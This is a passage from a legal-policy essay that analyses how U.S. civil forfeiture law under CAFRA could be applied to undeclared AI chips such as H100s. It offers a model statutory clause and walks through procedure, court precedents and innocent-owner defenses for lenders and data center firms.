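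Limiting forfeiture to knowing concealment would protect honest owners best, but it would bring back much of the difficulty of a prosecution because it requires proof that somebody knew. Courts can reduce that difficulty by inferring knowledge from objects and papers. In *Dobbins's Distillery*, prosecutors used letters and bills of lading from the tenant's office, and evidence of false labels or invented customer names could serve the same purpose in a chip case. But a company that files nothing and leaves its machines running may produce no such evidence. Non-declaration is therefore the better trigger for forfeiting the chips themselves, while knowing concealment is a suitable condition for taking other property or punishing people.

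### Contraband or merely forfeitable

The Congressional Research Service defines contraband per se as property "whose very possession has been outlawed". Congress could put undeclared chips in this category. The government would gain finality, because CAFRA does not let anyone assert an innocent owner's interest in contraband.

Contraband status is a poor fit for an H100, which is an ordinary commercial product and becomes lawful to hold once somebody registers it. That status would also affect people who had no duty to declare, such as a data center firm that houses the chips. It better suits the smallpox virus, which hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to keep.

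Congress could also make undeclared chips contraband by accident. The exception in the U.S. Code covers contraband "or other property that it is illegal to possess". A statute that said "no person shall possess an undeclared AI chip" would probably trigger the exception even without using the word "contraband", and lenders would lose their defense. A safer draft would make it unlawful to fail to declare a chip and would state that undeclared chips are not contraband for the purposes of CAFRA.

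### Racks, switches and buildings

A provision limited to processors would be hard to carry out. Manufacturers often mount eight H100s on one board inside a server, and officers who tried to remove them on site could damage them, so it makes sense to take the whole server. The case for taking networking equipment is less clear. High-speed switches connect servers and allow 64 chips to work as one machine, and an owner who kept them could rebuild the cluster more quickly. But a switch in a shared data center may also carry the traffic of customers who have obeyed the law.

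The existing models vary widely in how much property they cover. The gambling-devices section forfeits only the devices. For registered weapons, ATF's *Forfeitures* adds any vehicle, vessel or aircraft used to carry or conceal the firearm. Among the provisions that require no fraud, the rule on unregistered stills is the broadest and covers everything the registrant controls in the building. Applied to a data center, that rule could forfeit a company's declared chips and payroll servers along with the undeclared hardware.

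The best argument for including buildings is that landlords would check their tenants more carefully. But a data center can be worth far more than the chips one customer has hidden there, and closing it would hurt every other customer. CAFRA also makes buildings slow to take, because the government has to go to court for any real property and generally cannot seize it before winning. If the property only helped somebody commit an offense, the government must also prove a "substantial connection" between the property and the offense. Congress would lose little by leaving buildings out and fining landlords who knowingly help to hide chips.

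### CAFRA or customs procedure

Customs procedure favors the government because it puts most of the burden of proof on the claimant. One argument for such rules is that the claimant knows the facts. For spirits found outside an authorized place, the U.S. Code requires the claimant to show that nobody committed fraud and that the tax was lawfully paid.

This reasoning is weaker for chips because the government keeps the register. An official can search it for a serial number and swear that there is no entry. Officials might struggle to prove narrower facts, such as whether four lots of chips in four buildings have the same owner. A presumption on those facts would help the government more than a general shift in the burden of proof, and would do less harm to lenders and other third parties.

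Congress should specify which forfeiture procedure applies. CAFRA's exceptions depend partly on where a law sits in the U.S. Code, so a chip provision in Title 19 would fall outside CAFRA even if Congress had not intended that. It is unclear whether a provision in another title would also fall outside CAFRA if it borrowed customs procedure. The gambling and biological weapons statutes both borrow that procedure, but neither is on CAFRA's list of exceptions. Congress can also combine the two systems, as it did in the biological weapons statute, which uses customs procedure but leaves the burden of proof on the government.

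### Proving which chips are undeclared

Section 984 of the U.S. Code lets the government forfeit cash, bearer instruments, bank deposits and precious metals without identifying the particular property involved in an offense. It can take identical property from the same place or account, but it must sue within a year of the offense if it cannot trace the property directly. Until 2000 the section also covered "other fungible property", which might have included chips such as H100s, but only for money laundering and some related offenses. CAFRA replaced those words with "precious metals", so the government now has to connect each chip to the breach.

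How hard it is to prove that a chip is forfeitable depends on what triggers forfeiture. If the trigger is a past event, such as failing to deliver 64 particular chips in March, the government has to show that the chips it found in June are the same ones. If a chip is forfeitable for as long as it remains undeclared, its history hardly matters, because an owner who replaced one undeclared H100 with another could forfeit the replacement too.

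The remaining problem is telling declared chips from undeclared ones. Suppose a company declares 36 H100s and runs 100 in the same hall. If the serial numbers are accurate, officers can identify the other 64 by checking the chips against the register. If somebody has peeled off the labels, officers can't tell by looking which 64 are undeclared.

Officers can also identify chips electronically. Nvidia's management software can read a board's serial number, and each H100 contains a unique cryptographic key from the factory, which is much harder to change than a label. But officers would need a working chip and probably the manufacturer's help, and some older processors may have no such key. The register should record every identifier available, preferably for the processor itself, because a server's label is little help in tracing processors once someone has moved them to another machine.

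The law on guns and spirits suggests how to deal with altered or missing labels. The firearms chapter makes it an offense to remove or alter a serial number, and separate offenses to possess a weapon with an altered number or none. Spirits in a cask without the required mark are forfeitable for that reason alone. A chip statute could presume that any covered chip without a readable identifier is undeclared. Because repairers replace boards and labels wear off, the owner should be able to rebut the presumption by proving that the chip matches an entry in the register. The same presumption could apply when two chips carry the same number, which would suggest that somebody had copied it from a declared chip.

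Congress could instead extend section 984 to AI chips. The argument for this is that the surrender duty is about computing capacity, and one working H100 provides as much as another. The extension would matter most when an owner had sold undeclared chips and bought declared ones to replace them, because the government could then take the replacements. However, section 984 allows the government to take identical property "found in the same place", and a data hall, unlike most bank accounts, often holds the property of many unrelated customers. The extension could therefore expose another customer's H100s to forfeiture. It would also punish the owner by taking chips already under supervision, without recovering the undeclared ones. A fine equal to the value of the missing chips would be simpler, and the presumption about labels deals with most of the other cases.

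### British and European procedures

The United Kingdom has a general procedure for condemning seized goods, in Schedule 3 to the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979. Officials normally notify the owner of a seizure, and the owner has one month to object in writing. If nobody objects, the law treats the goods as condemned. Otherwise, officials must bring civil proceedings, usually in a magistrates' court in England and Wales, and the court must condemn the goods if they were liable to forfeiture when officials seized them. An owner's innocence is not a defense, though the owner can ask officials to restore the goods and appeal to a tribunal if they refuse. In England and Wales, the claimant or their solicitor must also swear that the goods belonged to the claimant, which would be difficult for someone hiding behind a shell company. Parliament would first have to make undeclared chips liable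 to forfeiture, because the schedule supplies only the procedure.

EU Directive 2024/1260 requires member states to allow confiscation without a conviction if a prosecution has begun but cannot continue because the suspect is ill, has absconded or has died, or because certain time limits have expired. The court must be satisfied that the property is linked to an offense for which it could otherwise have convicted the suspect, and the offense must be of a kind that can produce substantial economic benefit. This rule would help if the owner of hidden chips fled after being charged, but much less if investigators never identified a suspect. Failing to declare chips would also have to be a crime within the directive's scope. Member states had until November 23, 2026 to apply most of the directive. It sets minimum rules, so a member state could enact something closer to the British procedure.

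### A model clause

The following clause assumes that another part of the statute creates the surrender duty, defines AI chips and sets up the register.

1. An AI chip that has moved in interstate or foreign commerce is subject to civil forfeiture if the surrender duty applies to it and its holder has not declared it within 30 days after the deadline. This applies whenever the holder acquired the chip. Chips under common control count together, wherever they are.
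2. A late declaration prevents forfeiture under paragraph 1 if the agency receives it before officers arrive to inspect or seize the chip. Prosecutors may not use a declaration as evidence of an earlier offense, unless the declaration is false.
3. A declared chip is subject to civil forfeiture if the holder misses the surrender date and then fails, without good cause, to deliver it within 30 days of a written demand.
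4. A court shall presume that a chip is undeclared if it has no readable original identifier or shares an identifier with another chip. A claimant may rebut this by showing that the chip matches an entry in the register.
5. Forfeiture includes the server that holds the chip and any networking equipment that serves mainly forfeitable chips. It includes other movable property only if the owner knowingly used it to conceal undeclared chips. It does not include land or buildings.
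6. Section 983 of Title 18 governs forfeiture under this clause. For the purposes of that section, an undeclared chip is neither contraband nor property that it is illegal to possess.

In the 64-chip case, all the H100s become forfeitable once the 30 days have passed. Officers with a warrant record the serial numbers, find no match in the register and remove the servers. The government does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law.

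If the company had declared the chips the day before the officers arrived, it would have kept its title but would still have had to surrender them. If it had declared 40 and removed every label, the presumption would cover all 64 until the company came forward as a claimant and proved which ones it had declared. Splitting the chips into four lots of 16 would make the government's case harder to prove, because paragraph 1 requires common control. Prosecutors would need evidence such as a shared bank account or the same remote login, and they might not find any if the company had used four fronts and kept them separate.

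The data center firm keeps its building, racks and switches, except any switch that mainly serves the company's chips. Such a switch would be subject to forfeiture even if the firm knew nothing of the violation, so the firm might have to claim it as an innocent owner. The lender can bring its own claim, because paragraph 6 preserves CAFRA's innocent-owner defense.

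## From seizure to judgment and disposal

Officers who remove the company's servers from the data center only hold them until an agency or a court decides who has title. The government can still lose if it acts too late or fails to notify the right people. The steps below assume that Congress has enacted the model clause, so that CAFRA's rules apply.

### Securing the chips

Officers can take movable property without prior notice, according to the Congressional Research Service. To seize chips, they need probable cause and normally a warrant. A supporting affidavit might combine a distributor's sales record, evidence that the chips are in a particular building, and a statement that the register has no matching entry.

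Sometimes it makes more sense to leave the machines where they are, for example if the agency has nowhere to store them. Under 18 U.S.C. § 983(j), a court can freeze property in place and appoint a custodian. Prosecutors can get such an order fairly easily once they have filed a forfeiture complaint. Before they file, the court must notify the apparent owners, offer them a hearing, and find a substantial probability that the government will win and that the property will otherwise disappear. An order issued at this stage normally lasts no more than 90 days. If notice would put the chips at risk, the court can act on probable cause without telling the owner, but that order normally expires within 14 days.

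An order that only stopped the company from moving its chips would achieve little, because an H100 can go on training a model while it stays in its rack. The section allows any action needed to "preserve the availability of property", which clearly covers keeping the chips from disappearing but less clearly covers stopping their use. A chip statute should expressly allow the court to order the custodian to switch the machines off.

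### The $500,000 ceiling

What happens next depends mainly on how much the chips are worth. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that more than 80 percent of federal civil forfeitures are administrative. But customs law, which many other forfeiture statutes borrow for this purpose, generally limits administrative forfeiture to property worth $500,000 or less. The U.S. Code's *Seizure; value $500,000 or less, prohibited merchandise, transporting conveyances* makes three exceptions, under which value does not matter:

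- merchandise that nobody may lawfully import
- vessels, vehicles and aircraft that somebody used to import, export, transport or store illegal drugs or certain chemicals
- cash and other monetary instruments

At 2025 prices, the smallest covered chip cluster is worth almost exactly the ceiling amount, and the 64-chip cluster is worth far more. Prosecutors would have to sue for the 64 chips even if nobody claimed them.

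This could change as chips get cheaper. If an H100 fell to half its 2025 price, an agency could forfeit 32 of them without going to court, though counting the value of their servers would lower that number. All 64 would fit under the ceiling only if the price fell by three quarters. To save time, an agency might try to treat each eight-chip server as a separate seizure worth $250,000. But the text refers to the value of the seized merchandise, which more naturally means everything officers took at once, and a judge would probably be suspicious of the split.

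The exception for prohibited imports could matter more than the price. If Congress banned the import of AI chips, an agency could argue that any H100 was now merchandise of a prohibited kind, and forfeit a whole data hall of them administratively if nobody objected in time. That would be quick, but it would remove the judge from cases worth many millions of dollars. If Congress wants that result, it should say so explicitly.

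The model clause also does not authorize administrative forfeiture. Section 983 only regulates it, so the clause would need another sentence adopting the customs provisions, as section 981 does.

### Notice, claim and complaint

In an administrative forfeiture, the agency must send written notice to the people with an interest in the property as soon as practicable, no later than 60 days after the seizure. It has 90 days if state or local police seized the chips and handed them over. If the agency identifies an owner only later, it has 60 days from that point, which would be useful against a company whose owners are unknown. A senior official at the agency's headquarters can add 30 days, and a court can add further periods of 60 days. Either extension requires reason to believe that notice would cause serious harm, such as flight from prosecution or the destruction of evidence. The agency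 must also publish the notice for at least three successive weeks.

The letter sets a deadline for claims, which must be at least 35 days after the agency mails it. Someone who never receives the letter has until 30 days after the last publication of the notice. The claim must identify the property and state the claimant's interest in it, under penalty of perjury, but costs nothing to file. Customs procedure is harsher on claimants, who have only 20 days from the first publication and must post a bond, usually 10 percent of the property's value up to $5,000.

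If nobody files a claim, the agency declares the chips forfeited, and under the U.S. Code that declaration has the same force as a court judgment. A single claim stops this process, and prosecutors then have 90 days to either file a forfeiture complaint, or obtain an indictment that lists the chips and take steps to keep custody of them, or return the chips. A court can extend the period for good cause.

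The table compares two cases. In the first, officers find only one of the company's 16-chip lots, which is worth $450,000 at the time. Everyone acts on the last permitted day, except that the agency claim is filed on the earliest deadline the letter can set. In the second, officers find all 64 chips and prosecutors go straight to court.

| Step | Limit under CAFRA | 16 chips, starting with the agency | 64 chips, straight to court |
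|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Probable cause and normally a warrant | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Notice letter | 60 days after seizure | Day 60 | Not required if prosecutors sue by day 60 |
| Claim to the agency | At least 35 days after mailing | Day 95 | Does not apply |
| Forfeiture complaint | 90 days after the claim | Day 185 | Day 60 |
| Claim in court | 30 days after service of the complaint | Day 215 | Day 90 |
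| Answer to the complaint | 20 days after the claim in court | Day 235 | Day 110 |

The smaller case can therefore take nearly eight months before both sides have stated their positions. If the company does not respond, the agency can finish that case soon after day 95. In the larger case, prosecutors would also have to publish notice for unknown claimants. The Congressional Research Service quotes a rule that gives them 60 days from the first posting on the government's forfeiture website, so a default judgment might be possible soon after day 120.

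### Missed deadlines

If the agency sends the notice late, it must return the chips to whoever had them, but it can start a new forfeiture later. If prosecutors miss the 90-day deadline for the complaint, they must release the chips and can take no further civil action against them "in connection with the underlying offense". Courts have softened both rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Ninth Circuit held in 2013 that the government need not return property after a late notice if it has since begun a forfeiture case. Claimants can also lose the protection of the 90-day rule if they don't raise it.

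Returning undeclared chips would be a problem because they would go back to the data center firm that officers took them from, and the firm might reconnect its customer's machines. Section 983 lets the government keep contraband and other property that the person may not legally possess, but paragraph 6 of the model clause rules that out. Congress could keep paragraph 6 and add that any undeclared chip released before judgment must go to a monitored facility, in its owner's name.

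It is also unclear whether prosecutors who missed the 90-day deadline could still sue on the ground that the chips remained undeclared. They would argue that each day of silence was a new offense. The owner would answer that it was the same offense continuing, and would have a reasonable case under CAFRA's text. A chip statute could settle the point by requiring a new declaration within, say, 30 days of the chips' release.

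The government may also fail to notify someone who should have received a letter. If that person did not otherwise know of the seizure in time, they can ask a court to set aside an administrative forfeiture up to five years after the last publication of notice. The court must agree if the government knew or should have known of the person's interest and failed to take reasonable steps to notify them. In the example, the agency is most likely to miss the lender. Lenders normally record security interests in a public filing, so an agency that wrote only to the shell company's empty office would have trouble explaining why it had not searched those filings. If the court set aside the forfeiture, the government could start new proceedings against the lender's interest. If it had already disposed of the chips, it could proceed against a sum of money equal to the value of that interest at the time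 of disposal.

### Holding large clusters without a deadline

CAFRA's deadlines may give the least protection to owners of the largest clusters. The leading case is *Langbord v. Department of the Treasury*, which the full Third Circuit decided in 2016. It concerned ten 1933 double eagles, gold coins that the United States Mint had struck but never lawfully issued. The Langbord family found them in a safe deposit box and gave them to the Mint to authenticate, and the Mint kept them. The family filed a claim under CAFRA, and the government did not file a complaint within 90 days.

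A three-judge panel ordered the government to return the coins, but the full court disagreed. It held that the 90-day deadline runs only from a claim in a "nonjudicial civil forfeiture proceeding", and the Mint had never started one. A jury had found for the government, which kept the coins.

The court's reading fits CAFRA's text. The 90 days begin when someone files a claim with the agency, and the provision on those claims covers property seized in a nonjudicial proceeding. But the result is odd for chips, because an agency cannot normally start an administrative forfeiture of property worth more than $500,000. The owner of 16 H100s can start the 90 days with a letter, but the owner of 64 may have no way to start them. The decision binds only federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands. Prosecutors elsewhere could avoid the dispute by suing within 60 days,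 as in the table.

The government sometimes takes much longer. It held the flight trainers for almost 15 months before the Justice Department filed its complaint in January 2026. It held the superyacht Amadea for about a year and a half before suing in October 2023.

Without a statutory deadline, an owner has to rely on due process. In *United States v. $8,850* (1983), the Supreme Court considered the length of the delay, the government's reasons, whether the owner had asked for a decision, and any harm to the owner's defense. It accepted an 18-month delay. The Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure also let an owner ask a court to return the property. Both remedies are slow, so they do little for a company whose hardware loses value every month. Congress could do better by requiring prosecutors to file a complaint within 90 days of any seizure of chips, whatever they are worth.

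### Proving that the chips are forfeitable

Once prosecutors sue, the case follows Supplemental Rule G, part of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The U.S. Code's *Rule G. Forfeiture Actions in Rem* governs every forfeiture action in rem under a federal statute, and the older admiralty rules and ordinary civil rules fill any gaps. The complaint must describe the property with reasonable particularity and state enough facts to support a reasonable belief that the government can prove its case at trial. For 64 H100s, that would mean listing the serial numbers, the data center's address and the result of the register search. A court cannot dismiss the complaint merely because prosecutors lacked sufficient evidence when they filed it, and they may use evidence they gather later.

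Rule G also makes it difficult to claim property anonymously. Prosecutors can send claimants written questions about their identity and their relationship to the property, and the court can strike the claim of anyone who refuses to answer. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which a claimant refused on Fifth Amendment grounds and still had to prove standing, the right to take part in the proceeding. A business that claims property it holds for someone else must name that person. The data center firm could therefore claim the H100s on its customer's behalf only by identifying the customer, and the government might learn more from that than it had from the seizure.

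The financial risk of a frivolous claim is small. The fine is 10 percent of the property's value, capped at $5,000, which is trivial compared with $2 million of hardware. The risk of a perjury charge, and of revealing who controls the company, would deter a false claim more effectively.

At trial the government must meet CAFRA's preponderance standard, and the Congressional Research Service notes a Fifth Circuit decision holding that the government cannot do so with hearsay. That should not be a serious obstacle in a register case, because the Federal Rules of Evidence allow testimony that a diligent search of public records found no entry. Common control and missing labels are likely to cause more trouble.

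CAFRA's "substantial connection" test applies to property involved in a crime as well as property used to commit one. Undeclared chips meet it almost automatically, since the offense is failing to declare them. The test matters more for the equipment around them. Prosecutors seeking forfeiture of a switch would need traffic records or a wiring plan showing that it mainly served the 64 chips. A switch that carried the company's data for one afternoon would probably not qualify.

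Courts sometimes reject thin evidence. In 2022 the Fourth Circuit overturned a ruling that a claimant's cash was drug money, because a reasonable jury could have understood the facts in more than one way. A claimant who substantially prevails can recover reasonable attorneys' fees, so after a careless seizure the government may have to pay those fees as well as return the chips.

### Getting the chips back before trial

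An honest business could fail while it waits for a trial, since a company that rents out computing time on 64 H100s might have no other source of income. Such a business has little constitutional protection, because the Supreme Court held in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024) that owners have a right to a timely forfeiture hearing but not to a separate, earlier hearing on whether the government may keep the property in the meantime.

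That case began in Alabama in 2019, when police seized two cars after finding drugs in them. Neither owner had been driving. The state sued for the cars within two weeks, but the owners waited more than a year to get them back. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, relied on *$8,850* and on the long history of forfeiture without preliminary hearings.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the result but doubted whether much of modern civil forfeiture is constitutional. He noted that the early statutes mostly concerned piracy, customs and similar matters, and asked whether that history could justify taking ordinary property from people whom the government could easily sue. Seizing hidden chips from an unknown foreign owner is closer to the cases those statutes covered than seizing a family car is. Gorsuch's doubts would apply more strongly if the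 government seized processors from a university laboratory that had miscounted them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that police departments have a reason to seize and hold property when they can keep what is forfeited, and that long delays push owners into settling. She would have let lower courts weigh the owner's interest, the risk of error and the government's interest in each type of case. An early hearing on undeclared chips could be short, because the judge would mostly need to check the register.

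CAFRA's hardship release, in section 983(f), is a partial substitute. The claimant must have a right to possess the property and enough ties to the community to assure that it will be available at trial. The hardship must outweigh the risk that the claimant will hide, damage or transfer the property. The agency has 15 days to respond. After that, the claimant can petition a court, which normally has 30 days to decide.

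The shell company would almost certainly fail, since it has no staff and no ties to anywhere. The rental business and the university have better prospects, but section 983(f) does not cover property that the government needs as evidence, that is particularly suited to illegal use, or that the claimant is likely to use for further crimes. An H100 is no more suited to crime than other commercial hardware, so the second exception seems weak. The third is stronger if failure to declare chips is itself a crime, although an owner could answer it by declaring them immediately.

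A court that releases property can require inspections, insurance and a bond. These conditions protect the government's financial interest but do not keep the chips under supervision, which is another reason to provide for release to a monitored facility. Customs law would be worse in this respect because it lets an owner recover seized goods by depositing their value. A wealthy owner could in effect buy back undeclared chips.

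### Parallel prosecutions and chips abroad

A criminal investigation can pause the civil case. Under section 981(g) of Title 18, the court must stay the forfeiture case at the government's request if civil discovery would harm a related investigation or prosecution. A claimant who is under investigation can also obtain a stay if continuing the case would burden their right against self-incrimination. Companies have no such right, so only an individual claimant could obtain a stay on this ground.

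Prosecutors often have good reason to ask for a stay, because a claimant could otherwise use the civil case to question their witnesses. But a complex prosecution can take years, and the chips lose value during that time. Section 981(g) requires the court to make any order necessary to preserve the property's value or protect lienholders during the stay, so the lender could ask for the chips to be sold or used in a monitored facility.

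When chips are in another country, Section 1355 of Title 28 lets prosecutors sue for them either in a district where part of the offense took place or in Washington. But an American marshal cannot collect servers from a warehouse in Malaysia, so the government would need the local authorities to seize them and then hand them over or enforce the judgment. With the flight trainers, the government avoided this difficulty by bringing the containers to the United States before it sued. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, other member states would have their own duty to find and consolidate chips, which might make them more willing to help than states outside the treaty.

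### Custody and early sale

The Amadea shows how expensive it can be to hold property during a long case. The government seized the 106-meter yacht in 2022, alleging that it belonged to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire under American sanctions. Two other parties claimed it. Upkeep cost about $600,000 a month, and insurance brought the monthly total to $743,750. In February 2024 the government asked to sell the yacht before the case ended.

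Ho (2024), in *Opinion and Order*, refused to allow an early sale of the yacht Amadea. Rule G(7) allows such a sale if the cost of keeping property is excessive or disproportionate to its value, if the property is at risk of deterioration, or for other good cause. The government argued that $743,750 a month was excessive in itself. Ho read "excessive" to mean more than is usual for similar property, and found no evidence that the Amadea cost more to keep than other yachts of its size. He also found that the cost was not disproportionate, since each month it was only 0.32 percent of the yacht's appraised value of $230 million.

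In March 2025 the court ruled that the claimants were straw owners with no standing, and the government sold the yacht that September for $187 million (ПРАЙМ, *Возможная яхта бизнесмена Керимова ушла с молотка за 187 миллионов долларов*, 2026). By then it had spent $36 million on upkeep (Hessoun, *Yachts russes saisis*, 2026), about 19 percent of the sale price. At the monthly rate in Ho's opinion, a sale in June 2024 would have saved roughly $11 million.

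Sixty-four H100s fit in a few racks and should cost little to store unplugged, so prosecutors would struggle to show that the expense of keeping them is excessive. The loss comes instead from falling prices. If the chips lost 30 percent of their value each year, which is only an assumption, $2 million of hardware would be worth about $980,000 after two years.

Falling value can justify an early sale under Rule G(7) as "other good cause". Ho quotes the rule's official notes in support and cites a case in which the Fifth Circuit upheld the sale of an airplane partly because it was depreciating. Appeals courts generally leave such decisions to the trial judge. The lender could also ask for a sale, since the rule lets any party do so.

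An ordinary auction, however, would defeat the purpose of a surrender duty because the chips would go back on the market. Judges can consider that kind of risk. The Seventh Circuit once upheld a refusal to sell 81,454 cans of seized baby formula because mislabeling and unhygienic conditions might have endangered the buyers. For chips, the court could instead limit the sale to operators of monitored facilities. The price might be lower, but the hardware would stay under supervision, and the proceeds would replace it as the property in dispute.

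An early sale may even be better for an owner who later wins the case. That owner would receive the proceeds with interest. An owner who instead got back three-year-old processors could seek compensation for physical damage in custody, but probably not for the fall in their market price, because federal law limits what the government must pay a successful claimant.

### Resale, official use or destruction

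After a final judgment, the government can use or dispose of the chips in any way the statute allows. Under customs law, officials must sell forfeited goods at public auction "or otherwise dispose of the same according to law". They may also keep the property for official use or transfer it to another federal agency or to state and local police who helped with the case.

For undeclared chips, resale should be lawful only if the buyer keeps them in a monitored facility. Official use is attractive because a national laboratory could put 64 H100s to work the next day. But an agency that may keep the computers it seizes has a reason to look for the best ones, and foreign inspectors might question how it was using them. If the government kept chips, it would have to enter them in the register like any other owner.

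Destroying the chips is the simplest way to ensure that nobody uses them again. Under the draft treaty's certification rule, crushing the boards and filing a note would not be enough. The agency should also record their market value before destroying them, in case a lender with a valid claim appears within five years.

The sale of two oil tankers is a recent precedent for selling property to a buyer who will destroy it. MarineLink's *US Sells Seized Tankers for Scrap* (2026) reports that American forces seized the tankers in January 2026 and that a recycling company bought them that July for demolition in India. A court had authorized the sale, although the company's chief executive said the company was not really sure who had owned the tankers before. A similar sale of chips would raise only the scrap value of the boards, and officials would have to watch the work closely because processors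 are small and easy to steal.

### Who keeps the money

Critics argue that the government's interest in the proceeds distorts the process. Until 1984, nearly all the money from federal forfeitures went into the Treasury's general fund, and Congress decided how to spend it. Congress then created separate forfeiture funds, which pay for law enforcement. In fiscal year 2021, the Justice Department's fund received $1.383 billion and the Treasury's received $784 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two departments also passed about $185 million to state, local, tribal and foreign agencies that had helped them.

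There is evidence that budgets have influenced decisions. In 1990 the Attorney General told federal prosecutors, "We must significantly increase production to reach our budget target." A federal appeals court later complained that the agency that finds the grounds for a seizure and carries it out also absorbs the proceeds. In that case, the government had tried to forfeit charitable donations for orphans in a poor country on grounds the court considered dubious. These examples are old, and they are better evidence that the incentive exists than of how often it leads to bad seizures.

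The Justice Department defends forfeiture as a way to take away the profits and tools of crime and help compensate victims, under rules that protect owners. Its *The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 Legislative History* describes CAFRA as both a guarantee of due process and an expansion of forfeiture "as a weapon against crime". Representative Henry Hyde began the campaign for reform, but the final text combined his allies' protections for owners with law-enforcement provisions that came largely from the department's proposals.

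The department's spending partly supports both sides. For the 2023 fiscal year, the department expected to use $285 million from its fund to settle liens, mortgages and petitions from people seeking their property or its value. It also expected to spend $165 million on equipping cars, boats and planes for law enforcement.

Requiring the government to destroy forfeited chips would remove most of the profit motive, but someone would still have to pay for storage, expert help and destruction. It would also affect informants, whom the Justice Department can pay from its fund for information that leads to a forfeiture. Without the Attorney General's personal approval, a reward cannot exceed $500,000 or a quarter of the amount realized, whichever is less. Someone who reported $2 million of chips could receive up to $500,000 if the government sold them at that price, but almost nothing if it destroyed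 them. A surrender program that relied on whistleblowers would need a separate budget for rewards.

The main reform bill is the Fifth Amendment Integrity Restoration Act, or FAIR Act, which members of Congress have introduced in several versions since 2014. Recent versions would abolish administrative forfeiture and require the government to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. They would also stop the government from sharing proceeds with local police and send the money to the general fund. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2023, but that Congress ended without passing it. No version appears to have become law as of December 2026.

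The FAIR Act would change less for chips than for cash or cars. The government already has to go to court to forfeit a large cluster, and in a simple case a search of the register should meet the Act's higher standard of proof. The Act would make more difference if the company had divided its H100s among four front companies, because a shared login or a single common payment might show that common control was likely but not meet the higher standard.

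## Innocent owners, lenders and buyers

A register search can prove that the shell company's 64 chips are undeclared, but it is no evidence that the lender did anything wrong. Whether the lender recovers its money depends mainly on section 983(d), CAFRA's innocent-owner defense. Congress had to create that defense by statute because the Supreme Court had declined to find one in the Constitution.

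### When innocence was no defense

In March 1971 the Pearson Yacht Leasing Company leased a yacht to two residents of Puerto Rico. The authorities found marijuana on board in May 1972 and seized the yacht that July. They notified the lessees, who had registered the yacht, and nobody objected within the 15 days allowed. Pearson learned it had lost the yacht, worth $19,800, only when it tried to repossess it for unpaid rent.

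Both sides accepted that the company had known nothing about the drugs. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Supreme Court in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), upheld the forfeiture anyway. He reasoned that forfeiture stops further illegal use of a vessel and makes crime less profitable. He added that the risk of forfeiture might lead lessors and secured creditors to "exercise greater care in transferring possession of their property".

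Brennan left open a possible exception for owners whose property was taken without their consent, and for owners who had done everything reasonable to prevent its illegal use. Pearson had offered no proof of its precautions. According to a transcript of the argument published by the Supreme Court, its lease did require the lessee to use the yacht lawfully, insure Pearson's interest and keep paying rent even after a forfeiture, though the rent term would be worth little if the lessee had already stopped paying.

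Twenty-two years later the Court was stricter with innocent owners. Detroit police caught John Bennis with a prostitute in an 11-year-old Pontiac that he owned jointly with his wife, Tina, and Michigan took the whole car. The trial judge could have awarded her half the sale proceeds, but the couple had paid only $600 for the car, and costs would have left almost nothing to divide. In *Bennis v. Michigan*, Chief Justice Rehnquist (1996) held for a majority of five that she had no constitutional right to keep her share, even though she had not known what her husband would do. He cited "a long and unbroken line of cases" and said Brennan's remark about careful owners was not binding.

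One of the cases in that line, *Goldsmith-Grant* (1921), is especially bad for chip lenders. A dealer had sold a car on credit and kept title as security, but lost that security because the buyer used the car to carry bootleg spirits. Rehnquist also repeated an argument from a 1926 case that strict forfeiture saves courts from having to investigate whether an apparently innocent owner colluded with the wrongdoer. That argument has some force for chips, because the people behind a shell company could also control its lender.

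Justice John Paul Stevens answered in dissent that forfeiture cannot deter someone who has already taken every reasonable precaution. He explained the old ship cases by saying that the owner of a valuable vessel can be presumed to know its main use. This reasoning would not help the government much against a chip lessor, who knows the chips are used for computing but may not know whether anyone has declared them.

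The Court went further than the federal government had asked. In its brief in *Bennis*, the Department of Justice accepted that the Constitution bars punitive forfeiture if the owner proves they took all reasonable steps to prevent the illegal use. It argued only that this limit does not protect every claimant and that Tina Bennis had not shown that she took such steps.

### The defense Congress wrote in 2000

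Some federal forfeiture statutes already protected innocent owners, but courts disagreed about what those owners had to prove. According to the Congressional Research Service, some judges borrowed Brennan's language and required proof that the owner had done everything reasonable to prevent the illegal use.

Annual deposits in the main federal forfeiture fund had meanwhile risen from $27 million in 1985 to $556 million in 1993, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act* (1999). The committee had heard from Willie Jones, a Nashville landscaper who could not afford the bond required to contest the forfeiture of $9,000 in cash that officers seized from him at an airport in 1991. Most complaints, like his, were about procedure, but *Bennis* gave the reformers another complaint. In *Forfeiture Reform*, Hyde cited the decision as evidence that things had got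 worse since he first proposed a bill. Material in the Congressional Record (1999) argued that a uniform defense would protect businesses and others with a stake in property from losing it merely on a theory of negligence.

The Department of Justice's *The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000* traces the uniform innocent-owner defense to the department's own 1996 draft and counts it among the "pro-law enforcement provisions". That origin may help explain why the defense is fairly demanding.

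### What the claimant has to prove

Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the government must first show that the property is forfeitable. The claimant must then prove their innocence by a preponderance of the evidence. What they must prove depends on when they acquired their interest in the property.

An owner who already had an interest in the property when the illegal conduct took place can win by proving that they did not know of the conduct. They can also win by proving that, once they learned of it, they "did all that reasonably could be expected under the circumstances" to end that use of the property.

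The first route depends on what the owner actually knew. A lender that never asked about the register could therefore do better than one that asked and got a worrying answer. But courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and they usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. If a bank's loan officer received a report that the borrower had filed nothing, the bank could not plead ignorance on the grounds that its lawyers never saw it.

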